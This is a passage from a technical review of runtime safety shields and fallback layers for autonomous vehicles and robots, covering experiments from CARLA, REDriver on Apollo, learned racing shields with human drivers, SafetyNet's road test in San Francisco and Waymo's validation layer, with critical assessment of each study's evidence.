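When the shield rejects an action, there may be several safe replacements. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two scores for choosing among them. "Controllability" is the longest delay under which the car could still stay safe from a given state, and "robustness" is the smallest number of steps from that state to a forbidden one. Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages the score over all possible states and picks the action with the highest average.

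Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proves that either score can exceed the other by any amount in specially constructed games. In a grid experiment, however, both scores led to the same correction in most states. The driving shields use robustness, which takes less computation.

The grid experiment also measured the effect of delay. A robot with a hand-written controller collected treasure while a simulated child chased it, and the shield had to prevent them from colliding. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps with the robustness score.

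| Delay | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With the longest delay, the shield intervened about a third more often and the robot collected 37 per cent less treasure. Cano Córdoba also tested action masking. With it, the robot collected more treasure at every delay (50.1 with no delay and 30.2 with a three-step delay), but the shield intervened more often.

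### Junctions and crossings in CARLA

In the first CARLA scenario, two cars approach a junction without signals, and the shield controls only one of them. The shield's model records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. This gives about 1.15 million combinations. Every 0.5 s, each car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², or coast.

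Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested delays of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 s. Without delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and for longer, and it switched on and off repeatedly because the worst case it had prepared for often did not happen. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested, with various starting positions and speeds, but the researchers do not report how many scenarios they tested.

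They also report no CARLA run in which a shield designed for instant observation received delayed observations. The experiment therefore shows how accounting for delay changes the car's behaviour, but not how many crashes this prevents.

The model limits both cars' braking to 2 m/s². This is cautious for the shielded car, which can brake harder in the simulator, but it is a weakness for the other car, because it rules out a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in the middle of the junction. The published definition of a collision is also odd. Taken literally, it covers every state in which the two cars are equally far from the crossing, even if both are 50 m away on different roads.

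The second scenario has pedestrians at a crossing. The shield assumes they can move 1 m in any direction every 0.5 s, so with a delay of 1.5 s a pedestrian could be 3 m from the observed position. The car must not exceed 2 m/s when within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crossing than the car is, a rule that still permits contact at walking pace. Again, the shield braked earlier as the delay increased, and the car never broke the rule.

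The car occasionally entered a state in which the shield permitted no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to the nearest step. None of these cases led to a violation, but the shield's behaviour in such states is undefined, so the proof does not cover them.

Solving the junction game took 1.5 s without delay and 167 s with a delay of 1.5 s. The pedestrian game took 0.8 s and 119 s, respectively. The program solves the games in advance, so this does not slow the car's reactions, but a more detailed model would take longer to solve.

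### A learned controller in a car park

Cano Córdoba considers shields of this kind too conservative for practical use and also tested a probabilistic shield. This time the nominal controller was a policy trained with reinforcement learning to follow a planned path through a car park. The tests used moving pedestrians in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. The policy controlled the steering and pedals, but the shield could change only the pedals.

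For each action, the shield computes the probability of avoiding a collision if the car acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this probability is at least a fraction λ of the highest probability among the available actions. If λ is 0.6 and the highest probability is 0.75, the shield permits any action with a probability of at least 0.45. At least one action is therefore always permitted, but the shield permits riskier actions in situations that are already dangerous.

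To keep the model small, a separate copy of the shield handles each nearby pedestrian, and the car may take only actions that every copy permits. However, one pedestrian might require the car to brake while another requires it to accelerate, leaving no permitted action. Cano Córdoba did not encounter this conflict in the experiments, probably because braking hard is usually safe at low speed.

The tests compared the shield with automatic emergency braking in 20 arrangements of pedestrians. Adding the shield reduced the share of time that emergency braking was active from 19 to 8 per cent. The ride was smoother with the shield alone than with emergency braking alone, with an average jerk of 0.65 m/s³ instead of 1.00 m/s³. The average distance to the nearest pedestrian was similar, at 4.1 and 4.2 m. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

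The thesis reports no collision counts and no results for the policy without either safety system, so the experiment is better evidence about comfort than about safety. The model of pedestrians is also crude, since it lets them change direction completely at every step.

### Writing a traffic law as a formula

REDriver, a system by Sun and colleagues, enforces Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities such as speed may change over time. The language has 17 variables and 16 functions for driving, including the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the stop line. It comes from LawBreaker, an earlier tool for finding violations of traffic law in simulation.

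Article 38 of the regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but lets them turn right if they do not obstruct anyone. The first part of the formula requires that, at all times:

- if the light is red, the stop line or junction is less than 2 m ahead, and the car is not turning right,
- then its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s at some point in the next 3 s.

The law contains none of these numbers, so someone has to choose them before a program can check the rule. A different choice would change which trips count as legal.

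The second part of the formula covers right turns. If no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 m, the car must reach a speed above 0.5 m/s within 2 s, which makes proceeding an obligation rather than just a permission. If a pedestrian with priority is present, neither part applies, so the formula alone does not require a car turning right to give way.

### Measuring how close a plan is to a violation

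A formula in this logic is true or false, but REDriver also calculates a "robustness degree", which measures how far a plan is from a violation. (It is unrelated to the robustness score in the CARLA shields.) For the rule "speed stays below 90 km/h", the degree at each moment is 90 minus the speed. For a rule that must always hold, REDriver takes the lowest value over the whole plan, so a plan with a top speed of 85 km/h has a degree of 5. If two conditions must both hold, it takes the smaller of their values, and if either is enough, the larger. A degree of zero or less counts as a violation.

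REDriver applies this calculation to the trajectory that Apollo plans for the next few seconds, together with Apollo's predictions for traffic lights and other road users. In one example from *REDriver*, the car is 44 m from the stop line and Apollo predicts that the light will be red in 8 s. The last column gives the degree for the plan up to each moment.

| Time | Distance to stop line | Robustness degree |
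|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44.00 m | 42.00 |
| 2 s | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | 6.15 |
| 8 s | −0.75 m | 0 |

The rule takes effect 2 m before the line, so the degree is the distance minus 2 m in every row except the last. At 8 s, the plan puts the car across the line while the light is red.

### Changing the plan before a violation

REDriver intervenes when the degree to which the plan satisfies the law falls below a threshold, so it acts before the plan breaks the law. It finds the earliest moment when this happens and calculates how much each variable affects the degree at that point, using smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum. It then changes the variable that has the largest effect among those the car can control.

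With a threshold of 10 in the example, the degree is first too low at 6 s. The calculation gives equal weights of 0.5 to the distance from the stop line and the distance from the junction. REDriver therefore moves the planned position back by

(10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 m,

from 35.85 to 28.15 m along the road. This raises the degree to 13.85, more than the target of 10, because the stop line and the junction are at the same place and moving the car changes both distances. A shift of 3.85 m would have been enough.

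If a change lowers the degree, REDriver halves the change until the degree rises. Sun and colleagues prove that this always produces an improvement, but not that the new plan obeys the law or that the car can follow it. In the example, REDriver leaves the position at 8 s unchanged, so the plan still crosses the line, and the car would have to average 8.3 m/s instead of 4.5 m/s over the last two seconds. Apollo plans again before the car gets that far, and REDriver checks each new plan. But REDriver has no safe set and no fallback if repeated changes are not enough.

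A second check covers commands that are not part of the trajectory, such as switching on the fog lights. REDriver can correct these directly.

### Results on Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 in LGSVL, another detailed driving simulator. They used scenarios in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic laws more than half the time, and ran each one 100 times. They counted a law as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs with REDriver.

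By this standard, REDriver enforced 7 of the 14 clauses tested. These seven concern traffic lights, lane changes and speed limits, and the share of runs that obeyed the law rose by 30 to 56 percentage points. The gains were measured at the best threshold for each law, so a single threshold for all of them would do less well. Sun and colleagues attribute the other seven failures to missing features in the simulator. For example, the simulated car has no fog lights, so the command to switch them on had no effect.

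They examined Article 38 in more detail at three junctions. The table shows how many of 100 runs with Apollo 7.0 obeyed the law.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo usually erred by stopping at a green light when it had room to go. REDriver corrected this by making the car drive on, which reduced the average trip at the double-lined junction from 71 to about 45 s. This is unusual, since most of the other shields make the car more cautious. *REDriver* does not report collisions for these runs, so it is unclear whether the bolder driving was less safe.

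Traffic was heavy at the T-junction, and Apollo often issued an emergency stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory. REDriver's changes then had no effect. This priority is sensible, because a car should not drive into traffic to comply with a rule about green lights. The best result was 55 runs instead of 45, a difference that could be due to chance.

Performance dropped sharply at a threshold of 1.0 because many legal plans have a degree of exactly 1, and REDriver started to change plans that needed no correction. At the single-direction junction, it changed about 4 per cent of plans with a threshold of 0.9 and 43 per cent with a threshold of 1.0. Part of the difficulty is that a degree of 1 can mean a metre or a metre per second, depending on which part of the formula is closest to a violation.

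The check took about 2 ms per plan on average and at most 12 ms, which added 4 to 6 per cent to Apollo's planning time. The average change to a planned position was less than a metre.

*FixDrive* (2025) describes a different way to correct violations, tested on Apollo 9.0. The method finds the moment in a recorded drive when a violation or near miss occurred, and sends a description and an image of the scene to a multimodal language model. The model proposes a change to Apollo's general driving strategy, which the method then tests in simulation. The slow steps happen outside the control loop, but testing a new strategy on one scenario does not guarantee that the car will obey the law in others.

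### When perception is wrong

The CARLA shields and REDriver both need correct sensor data, so neither can protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. The CARLA shields also need measurements no older than a known limit. They allow for every movement of other road users within the model's limits, so they do not need to predict what those users will do. REDriver does need a correct prediction of how the traffic and the lights will change. Its threshold leaves some margin for wrong predictions, but none of the experiments tested how much.

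In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested hand-written emergency braking and cruise control in simulation, deliberately introducing errors into object detection. With correct detections, the car followed another vehicle on a motorway without colliding. When the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the detections, the car braked too late and crashed in a substantial share of runs. False obstacles made the car brake hard unnecessarily, which could lead to a rear-end collision.

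One way to reduce false alarms is to ignore a new obstacle until it has been visible for a short time, but this adds delay. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 6 m during a 0.4 s wait for confirmation, just as it would during a 0.4 s sensor delay.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) considers every state that could have produced an uncertain measurement, much as the CARLA shields do for a delayed one. It applies this method to simulated cruise control in different weather conditions, including rain and fog. The learned part of the system was its perception, with one neural network to detect vehicles and another to find the lane. A third network learned which true positions were consistent with each estimate. The system then gave the controller the most dangerous of these positions instead of the original estimate, correcting the controller's input rather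 than its action.

Miao and colleagues tested 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated the safety rule. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73 per cent) and increased completion time by 2.8 per cent on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to the set of possible positions omitting the true one. A set learned from data can always have such gaps, and the program cannot detect them when they occur.

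Stronger guarantees exist for tasks simpler than road driving. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calculate a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Its shield permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. The case study is a system that uses neural networks for vision to guide aircraft along taxiways.

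Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that this approach relies on conformal prediction, which requires new data to resemble the old. The data may not do so under a different controller, which takes the vehicle into different states. They instead estimate how often the perception system confuses each state with another, and calculate a confidence interval for each rate. These rates do not depend on how often the vehicle visits a state.

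The shield combines the intervals with its observations so far to find a range for the probability that an action is safe. It permits the action only if the lowest value in the range meets a threshold. For instance, if the probability lies between 0.90 and 0.97, a shield with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the action. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. The method was safer than earlier shields on four benchmarks, including aircraft taxiing. However, the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks it.

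Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, gave up the guarantee in order to handle real traffic scenes. They took recorded scenes from Las Vegas, removed a road user from what the planner could observe, and trained a neural network to judge whether the resulting plan was still safe. If it was not, the network suggested another plan. The planner was not learned.

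The network ran 42 times a second, missed 8.5 per cent of unsafe plans and rejected 8.1 per cent of safe ones. If one plan in a hundred were unsafe, about nine in ten of the network's alarms would be false. The network also needs a separate monitor to report roughly where the missed road user is, so it cannot help if the monitor also misses them.

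## A learned shield that corrects a human driver

In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues treat a human driver as the nominal controller. Their learned shield adjusts the driver's steering and pedal inputs to keep a simulated racing car on the track and out of collisions. Its fallback is a learned policy that drives as safely as it can. Because people can describe how an intervention feels, the study tested the drivers' sense of control as well as their safety.

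### Learning how safe each action is

The shield uses the Hamilton-Jacobi value V, the smallest future margin to a forbidden state under the best possible driving. A realistic car has too many variables to compute V with the direct numerical method, so the researchers used Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator. They treated it as a black box that takes a driver's inputs and returns the car's next state.

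They trained a neural network by trial and error in this simulator. The network learns a value Q(x, u) for each state x and action u. This value is the smallest margin that results if the car takes action u now and the best available actions afterwards:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }.

Here g(x) is the current margin, such as the distance to the edge of the track, and x′ is the state that follows action u. V(x) is the highest Q of any action in state x, and the fallback is meant to choose that action. This network learns from simulated driving, whereas SECURE learned its barrier from people's demonstrations.

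After training, the network can rate an action without predicting the next state, which saves time. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, used the same kind of value on a robot arm with cameras. Their program rated 7,600 actions in about 10 ms, while a version that first predicted the outcome of each action took 115 ms to rate 30.

### Turning the value into a correction

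In each cycle, the shield picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ αV(x),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. By definition, Q(x, u) is never greater than the value of the next state, so V can fall by at most a fraction 1 − α per cycle and cannot become negative. The safest action always qualifies, because its Q equals V(x). The exact value is therefore a valid control barrier function, which removes the usual difficulty of finding one by hand.

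The researchers compared this shield with a "last-resort" shield, which hands control to the fallback when V falls too low. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, d’Oleire Uquillas explains the difference with the example of braking late into a sharp corner.

Suppose a car approaches a hairpin at 50 m/s (180 km/h), can take the corner at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 10 m/s². It needs

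(50² − 20²)/(2 × 10) = 105 m

to slow down. For this example, let V be the distance to spare, meaning the distance to the corner minus the distance needed for full braking. The driver holds the speed and does not brake.

The last-resort shield does nothing until the car is about 105 m from the corner, then brakes at 10 m/s² and takes over the steering. The gradual shield, with α = 0.9 and ten checks a second, starts at 155 m. At 50 m/s, it requires braking at about 2 m/s² with 40 m to spare, 5 m/s² with 25 m and 8 m/s² with 10 m. If the driver still does nothing, the braking takes almost two seconds to build up to 8 m/s². The shield leaves the driver's braking unchanged if it is already hard enough.

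Early correction also affects a skilled driver who means to brake 110 m from the corner and would have made the turn. A smaller α makes the shield less conservative. With α = 0.5, the car can hold 50 m/s until it has 10 m to spare, but the braking then builds up much faster.

### A study with 83 drivers

Eighty-three people with different levels of driving skill used the simulator in person. The researchers assigned each person to one of three groups, which had no shield, the last-resort shield or the gradual shield. Everyone completed three sessions. The shields were active only in the second, and the first gave a baseline for each group. The gradual shield also displayed how much it was changing each input.

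The gradual shield made large corrections less often than the last-resort shield, so the car's inputs stayed closer to what the driver intended. The table compares the gradual shield with the other two conditions in the second session. "Better" means a statistically significant improvement at the 5 per cent level or stricter.

| Measure | Compared with no shield | Compared with last-resort shield |
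|---|---|---|
| Failures (leaving the track or colliding) | Better | No significant difference |
| Confidence in the shield's reliability | Better | No significant difference |
| Sense of control | No significant difference | Better |
| Measured smoothness of inputs and motion | No significant difference | Better |
| Reported smoothness | No significant difference | Better |
| Satisfaction | Better | Better |

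Failures with the gradual shield were close to zero. It had fewer failures of both kinds than the last-resort shield, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence for gradual correction therefore mainly concerns how people experience it rather than whether it protects them better.

*Safety with Agency* concludes that the shield does not compromise the driver's sense of control, but it reports significance levels without effect sizes. The unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness. If the three groups were about equal in size, an ordinary statistical test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation. The results are therefore consistent with either no loss of control or a moderate one.

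The two shields also differ in both when they intervene and how closely they follow the driver. The gradual shield intervenes progressively and stays close to the driver's action, while the last-resort shield intervenes late and ignores what the driver is doing. In the hairpin example, the last-resort shield would take over even from a driver who had just started to brake fully. The researchers suggest that both differences made the gradual shield smoother. A third shield that intervened late but made the smallest sufficient correction would have separated the two effects.

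A smaller study supports the idea that agreement with the driver matters. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to overtake other vehicles in a driving simulator with partly automated steering. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver applied more than a slight force. The automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist, so the drivers had to correct it, whereas in the racing study the automation corrected the driver.

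The more the drivers and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. They said they disliked resistance to their steering but welcomed subtle guidance that matched what they wanted to do. A shield has to resist a driver who is about to crash, so it cannot avoid all such conflict. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the participants were few and had similar backgrounds.

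Drivers may also come to rely on gentle corrections. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) tested steering assistance that faded as the driver improved. People trained this way drove better and more consistently than those trained with full assistance or none. Assistance that improves safety in the moment may therefore not be the best way to improve a driver's skill.

### What a learned value can guarantee

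Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a similar value for a humanoid robot and describe it as a practical estimate instead of a formal certificate. One reason is approximation error, and the other is a change to the equation that makes training more stable. The network learns to match

(1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) },

where the discount γ is slightly below 1. This gives some weight to the present margin even if a crash is unavoidable. Suppose a car has a margin of 10 now, but every action leads to a crash with a value of −1. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the shield would treat the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, it gives −0.89, which has the correct sign.

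Approximation errors are most likely for actions that are rare in the network's training data. Nakamura and colleagues found that a value trained only on the fallback's behaviour was unreliable for other controllers' actions. Their robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. When they forced it to make an unsafe lift, the arm spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials with a shield trained this way. Training on equal amounts of data from the fallback and the task policy reduced the spills. For a shield that corrects people, the equivalent would be to include human driving in the training data, especially beginners' mistakes.

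Oh, Lidard and colleagues tested their learned value by having drivers of different abilities push the car to its limits. The test is demanding but covers only the situations those drivers encountered. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, proposes using conformal prediction to decide when a learned fallback should take over and to calculate a probabilistic guarantee. Such a guarantee would cover only drivers similar to those in the calibration data.

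*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) aims to prove formally that the system can never leave the learned safe set. Such a proof normally requires equations for the system's motion, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

The racing shield's equation also has no term for disturbances. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to worst-case disturbances, still without a written model. The learned value can then account for effects such as wind or modelling error, but it remains an approximation.

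### From the simulator to a real car

Lidard and colleagues trained and tested their shield in the same simulator, so they never tested its value function on a car that behaved differently. *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* (2025) stresses the need for rigorous validation when researchers use simulators to study vehicle stability.

In the hairpin example, suppose the tyres can provide only 8 m/s² of braking, not the 10 m/s² the shield has learned. The car then needs 131 m to slow to 20 m/s. With the last-resort shield, a driver who never brakes would reach the corner at about 29 m/s. With the gradual shield, the car would reach it at about 23 m/s because braking would start earlier. Gradual correction reduces the effect of the error, but not enough to keep the car on the track.

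Researchers have tested gradual correction on a real car, though with hand-written barrier functions. In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) had a driver try to steer out of a virtual lane at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The shield kept the car in the lane, and sideways acceleration stayed below 2 m/s². The car sometimes went slightly outside the calculated safe set, but the set was smaller than the lane, which compensated for modelling errors. Their model ignores tyre slip, so it would need extending for higher speeds. They left the shield's effect on the driver's feeling of control to future work.

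*Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed model to help a driver drift the same test vehicle without spinning. The vehicle imitated driving on a slippery surface. In one simulation, the driver requested 856 Nm of torque at the rear axle, and the shield reduced it by up to 678 Nm while steering into the slide. Tests on a closed course confirmed that the method could keep the car in a recoverable state. The shield allowed small violations of the barrier condition so that its calculation always had a solution.

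These experiments show that a car can make such corrections, but not how ordinary drivers would react to them. Racing drivers try to stay close to the limit of grip, so they may expect frequent corrections. Drivers on public roads normally stay far from the limit, so they might experience an intervention only a few times a year, and it could surprise them. The safe set on a road also depends on other people, whose behaviour is harder to simulate than a racing circuit.

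### Correcting a learned controller

Even with no human driver to disturb, an abrupt override can stop a learned controller from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues tested this in 60 trials per method, using a policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations how to lift the bag of sweets. Without a shield, the arm spilled sweets in 62 per cent of trials and succeeded in the rest. A shield that switched to the fallback prevented every spill, but the arm failed to lift the bag in 62 per cent of trials. With gradual correction, the arm never spilled and succeeded in 80 per cent of trials.

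The improvement depended on the network's value changing smoothly. The researchers had labelled images only as safe or failed, and a network trained on such labels tends to give almost the same value until just before a spill, so the shield gets no early warning. A version with this problem succeeded in only 38 per cent of trials, the same as the switching shield. Training the network to avoid sudden jumps solved this without extra labels. Even then, some corrections pushed the policy into situations it had not learned to handle.

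Gradual correction may also limit how well a policy can eventually perform. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes a shield that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The gradual shield also changes actions that would keep the system inside that set, such as holding speed with 40 m to spare before the hairpin. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a policy trained with gradual correction can match the best safe policy.

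Zhang and colleagues trained their policy together with a learned shield so that the policy could adapt to the shield's corrections. In a simulated driving task, it earned an average reward of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for a policy trained without accounting for the corrections. Their shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted value safe, but it doesn't limit how fast the safety margin can shrink.

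Another test of the method used a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering an area representing a person. With the shield, the humanoid stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 episodes, compared with 80.4 per cent without a shield, and kept 97 per cent of the reward. A hand-written barrier function kept it out almost as often, in 99.7 per cent of episodes, with a similar reward.

When someone pushed the simulated robot, the learned shield kept it out of the protected area in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 84.5 per cent for the best hand-written shield. If no action appeared safe, the learned shield favoured the action with the least predicted intrusion, which sometimes made the robot fall away from the protected area. The researchers demonstrated this on a physical robot, using boxes in place of a person, but collected no safety statistics from it.

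## Safety checks on learned planners on public roads

Krasowski, Prebet and their colleagues tested learned driving policies with shields only in simulation. On a public road, the shield also has to handle perception errors and situations that nobody simulated, and it has to limit needless stops, which passengers and the drivers behind notice.

The most detailed published test on public roads comes from Toyota's Woven Planet. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a rule-based fallback layer to a planner trained on human driving and let the system drive a car in San Francisco. Waymo and NVIDIA describe comparable layers in their current systems but publish far less about how the layers perform.

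### Checking a planned trajectory

The nominal controller in SafetyNet is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. It receives the positions of nearby road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the intended route, and outputs a trajectory for the next few seconds. Training minimised the distance between this trajectory and the one the human driver took, with small penalties for sharp turns and jerky motion. The researchers also displaced the car in some training examples to teach the network to recover from its own errors.

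The fallback layer tests each trajectory in three ways:

- The car must be physically able to follow it. The layer checks acceleration, jerk, curvature and the speed of steering against limits from vehicle tests, and usually applies tighter limits for comfort.
- It must be legal. The car may not run a red light or a stop sign, violate another road user's right of way or leave the drivable surface.
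- It must not lead to a collision. The layer compares the car's planned positions with the predicted positions of other road users, and also checks the distance, the time to collision and the time gap to other vehicles.

If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates a set of alternatives that follow the lane, either by keeping a set speed, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead or making an emergency stop. It applies the same checks to these candidates and executes the one closest to the planner's trajectory τ̄:

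τ = the passing candidate τᵢ that minimises ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖.

Suppose the planner's trajectory covers 20 m in the next two seconds and would hit the back of a bus. A candidate that keeps the present speed covers 18 m and also fails. One that follows the bus at a distance covers 14 m, and an emergency stop covers 8 m. If both of these pass, the layer selects the one that follows the bus because it is closer to the original plan. The car makes an emergency stop only if no other passing candidate is closer to that plan. Vitelli and colleagues do not say what happens if every candidate fails.

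Like REDriver, SafetyNet has no safe set. Its collision check uses predictions of what other road users will do, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and reachability analysis use limits on their motion. An accepted trajectory can therefore still lead to a crash if another driver does something unexpected. The layer guarantees only that an executed trajectory has passed the checks, although Vitelli and colleagues write of safety guarantees.

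*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learned planner that scores candidate trajectories after a safety filter removes the unsafe ones, a form of action masking. The filter modifies each trajectory before checking it against stated assumptions about other road users. According to the paper, this modification requires few assumptions and recursively guarantees that a safe option remains available at the next step. The paper contrasts this with SafetyNet, which moves the planner's choice to the nearest member of a separate, ad hoc set of trajectories.

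### Fewer collisions, more waiting

Vitelli and colleagues collected 380 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, trained the planner on 300 hours and used the other 80 for testing. In the simulated tests, other road users could slow down to avoid the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
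|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Excessive slowness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +30% |

A collision here means coming within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. A close call means coming within 25 cm of another road user, or having a time to collision of less than 1.5 s or a gap of less than 1 s. Close calls may have fallen less than collisions because some prevented collisions became close calls.

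The improvement in comfort is surprising, since shields usually add abrupt braking. It probably comes from the feasibility check, which rejects jerky trajectories even if they are safe. However, the car made less progress with the layer. The last row shows the number of cases in which the car was both behind the human driver's recorded position and at least 5 m/s slower, which happened often even without the layer.

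The 95 per cent reduction in collisions starts from a poor baseline. The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, and the complete system still had one about every 217 miles. The second figure is probably based on only a few collisions. At an average of 15 mph, 80 hours of driving would cover 1,200 miles and include five or six collisions.

More training data improved the planner but did not remove the need for the layer. The average error in its predicted position four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 m with five hours of data to 1.22 m with 150 hours, but only to 1.18 m with 300 hours. Collisions declined slowly without the layer and were close to zero with it, regardless of the amount of data. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that a developer could safely deploy even an immature planner with the layer. The simulation is not enough to support this conclusion, because a worse planner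 relies more often on the layer and therefore on the predictions behind its collision check.

In the rejected trajectories, the planner cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were the size of ordinary cars, which in one case would have led to a collision with a bus. Near traffic lights, it sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic. The paper attributes this failure to yield to the displaced training examples, which were supposed to make the planner more robust.

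The layer also missed some dangers. In one simulated case, it accepted a trajectory that took the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, and an oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. The layer could no longer find a trajectory with a comfortable gap. It had no rule against driving near the lane's edge, and it did not fully allow for prediction errors.

### 150 miles in San Francisco

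The road test covered more than 150 miles (240 km) of busy streets in central San Francisco, with human safety drivers at the wheel. The learned planner merged, yielded to pedestrians and edged around parked cars. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time.

Vitelli and colleagues report that the safety layer overrode the learned planner for 8 per cent of the time. They take the other 92 per cent as confirmation that the planner can drive safely most of the time but still needs the layer. This is one of the few published intervention figures for a shield around a learned planner in real traffic, but it is hard to interpret. It measures time rather than the number of interventions, and it does not separate dangerous trajectories from merely uncomfortable ones. Vitelli and colleagues also do not report how many interventions were unnecessary.

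The paper does not report how many collisions or safety-driver takeovers occurred on the road. Even a collision-free test would have been weak evidence, because at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car has about a 50 per cent chance of completing 150 miles without a collision.

A more recent test of about the same length measured human takeovers instead. *EponaX* (2026) describes a learned policy that drove three laps of each of four loops in Shanghai, about 240 km in total, by day and night and partly in rain. The driver intervened 12 times, or about five times per 100 km, because of wide turns and other safety-related problems. On one loop the rate was 10.3 per 100 km. These figures measure the policy's mistakes as judged by a driver, so they cannot be compared with the 7.9 per cent. A test that recorded both driver and shield interventions could show how often a shield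 would have acted in the situations that worried the driver, and how often it would have acted when the driver was content.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to correct a bad trajectory. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories a generative model produces. The model represents its surroundings partly as a list of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Waymo says this lets it check trajectories while the car is driving, which would be harder if the model converted camera images directly into steering commands.

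Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not a small set of rules like SafetyNet's, though the limits it checks may be fixed. Waymo does not explain what the car does after a rejection or what the layer assumes about other drivers.

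It is also unclear how independent the layer is. The 2026 article calls it independent, but according to the 2025 article, the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the planner and the layer rely on the same list of objects, both could miss a pedestrian who is not on it.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that safe deployment takes more than better AI, because even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, its long head start is worth less if newer rivals can catch up with a better model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an academic survey, also predicts that practical end-to-end driving systems will need runtime checks. It finds that the public evidence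 for learned planners still consists mainly of benchmark results.

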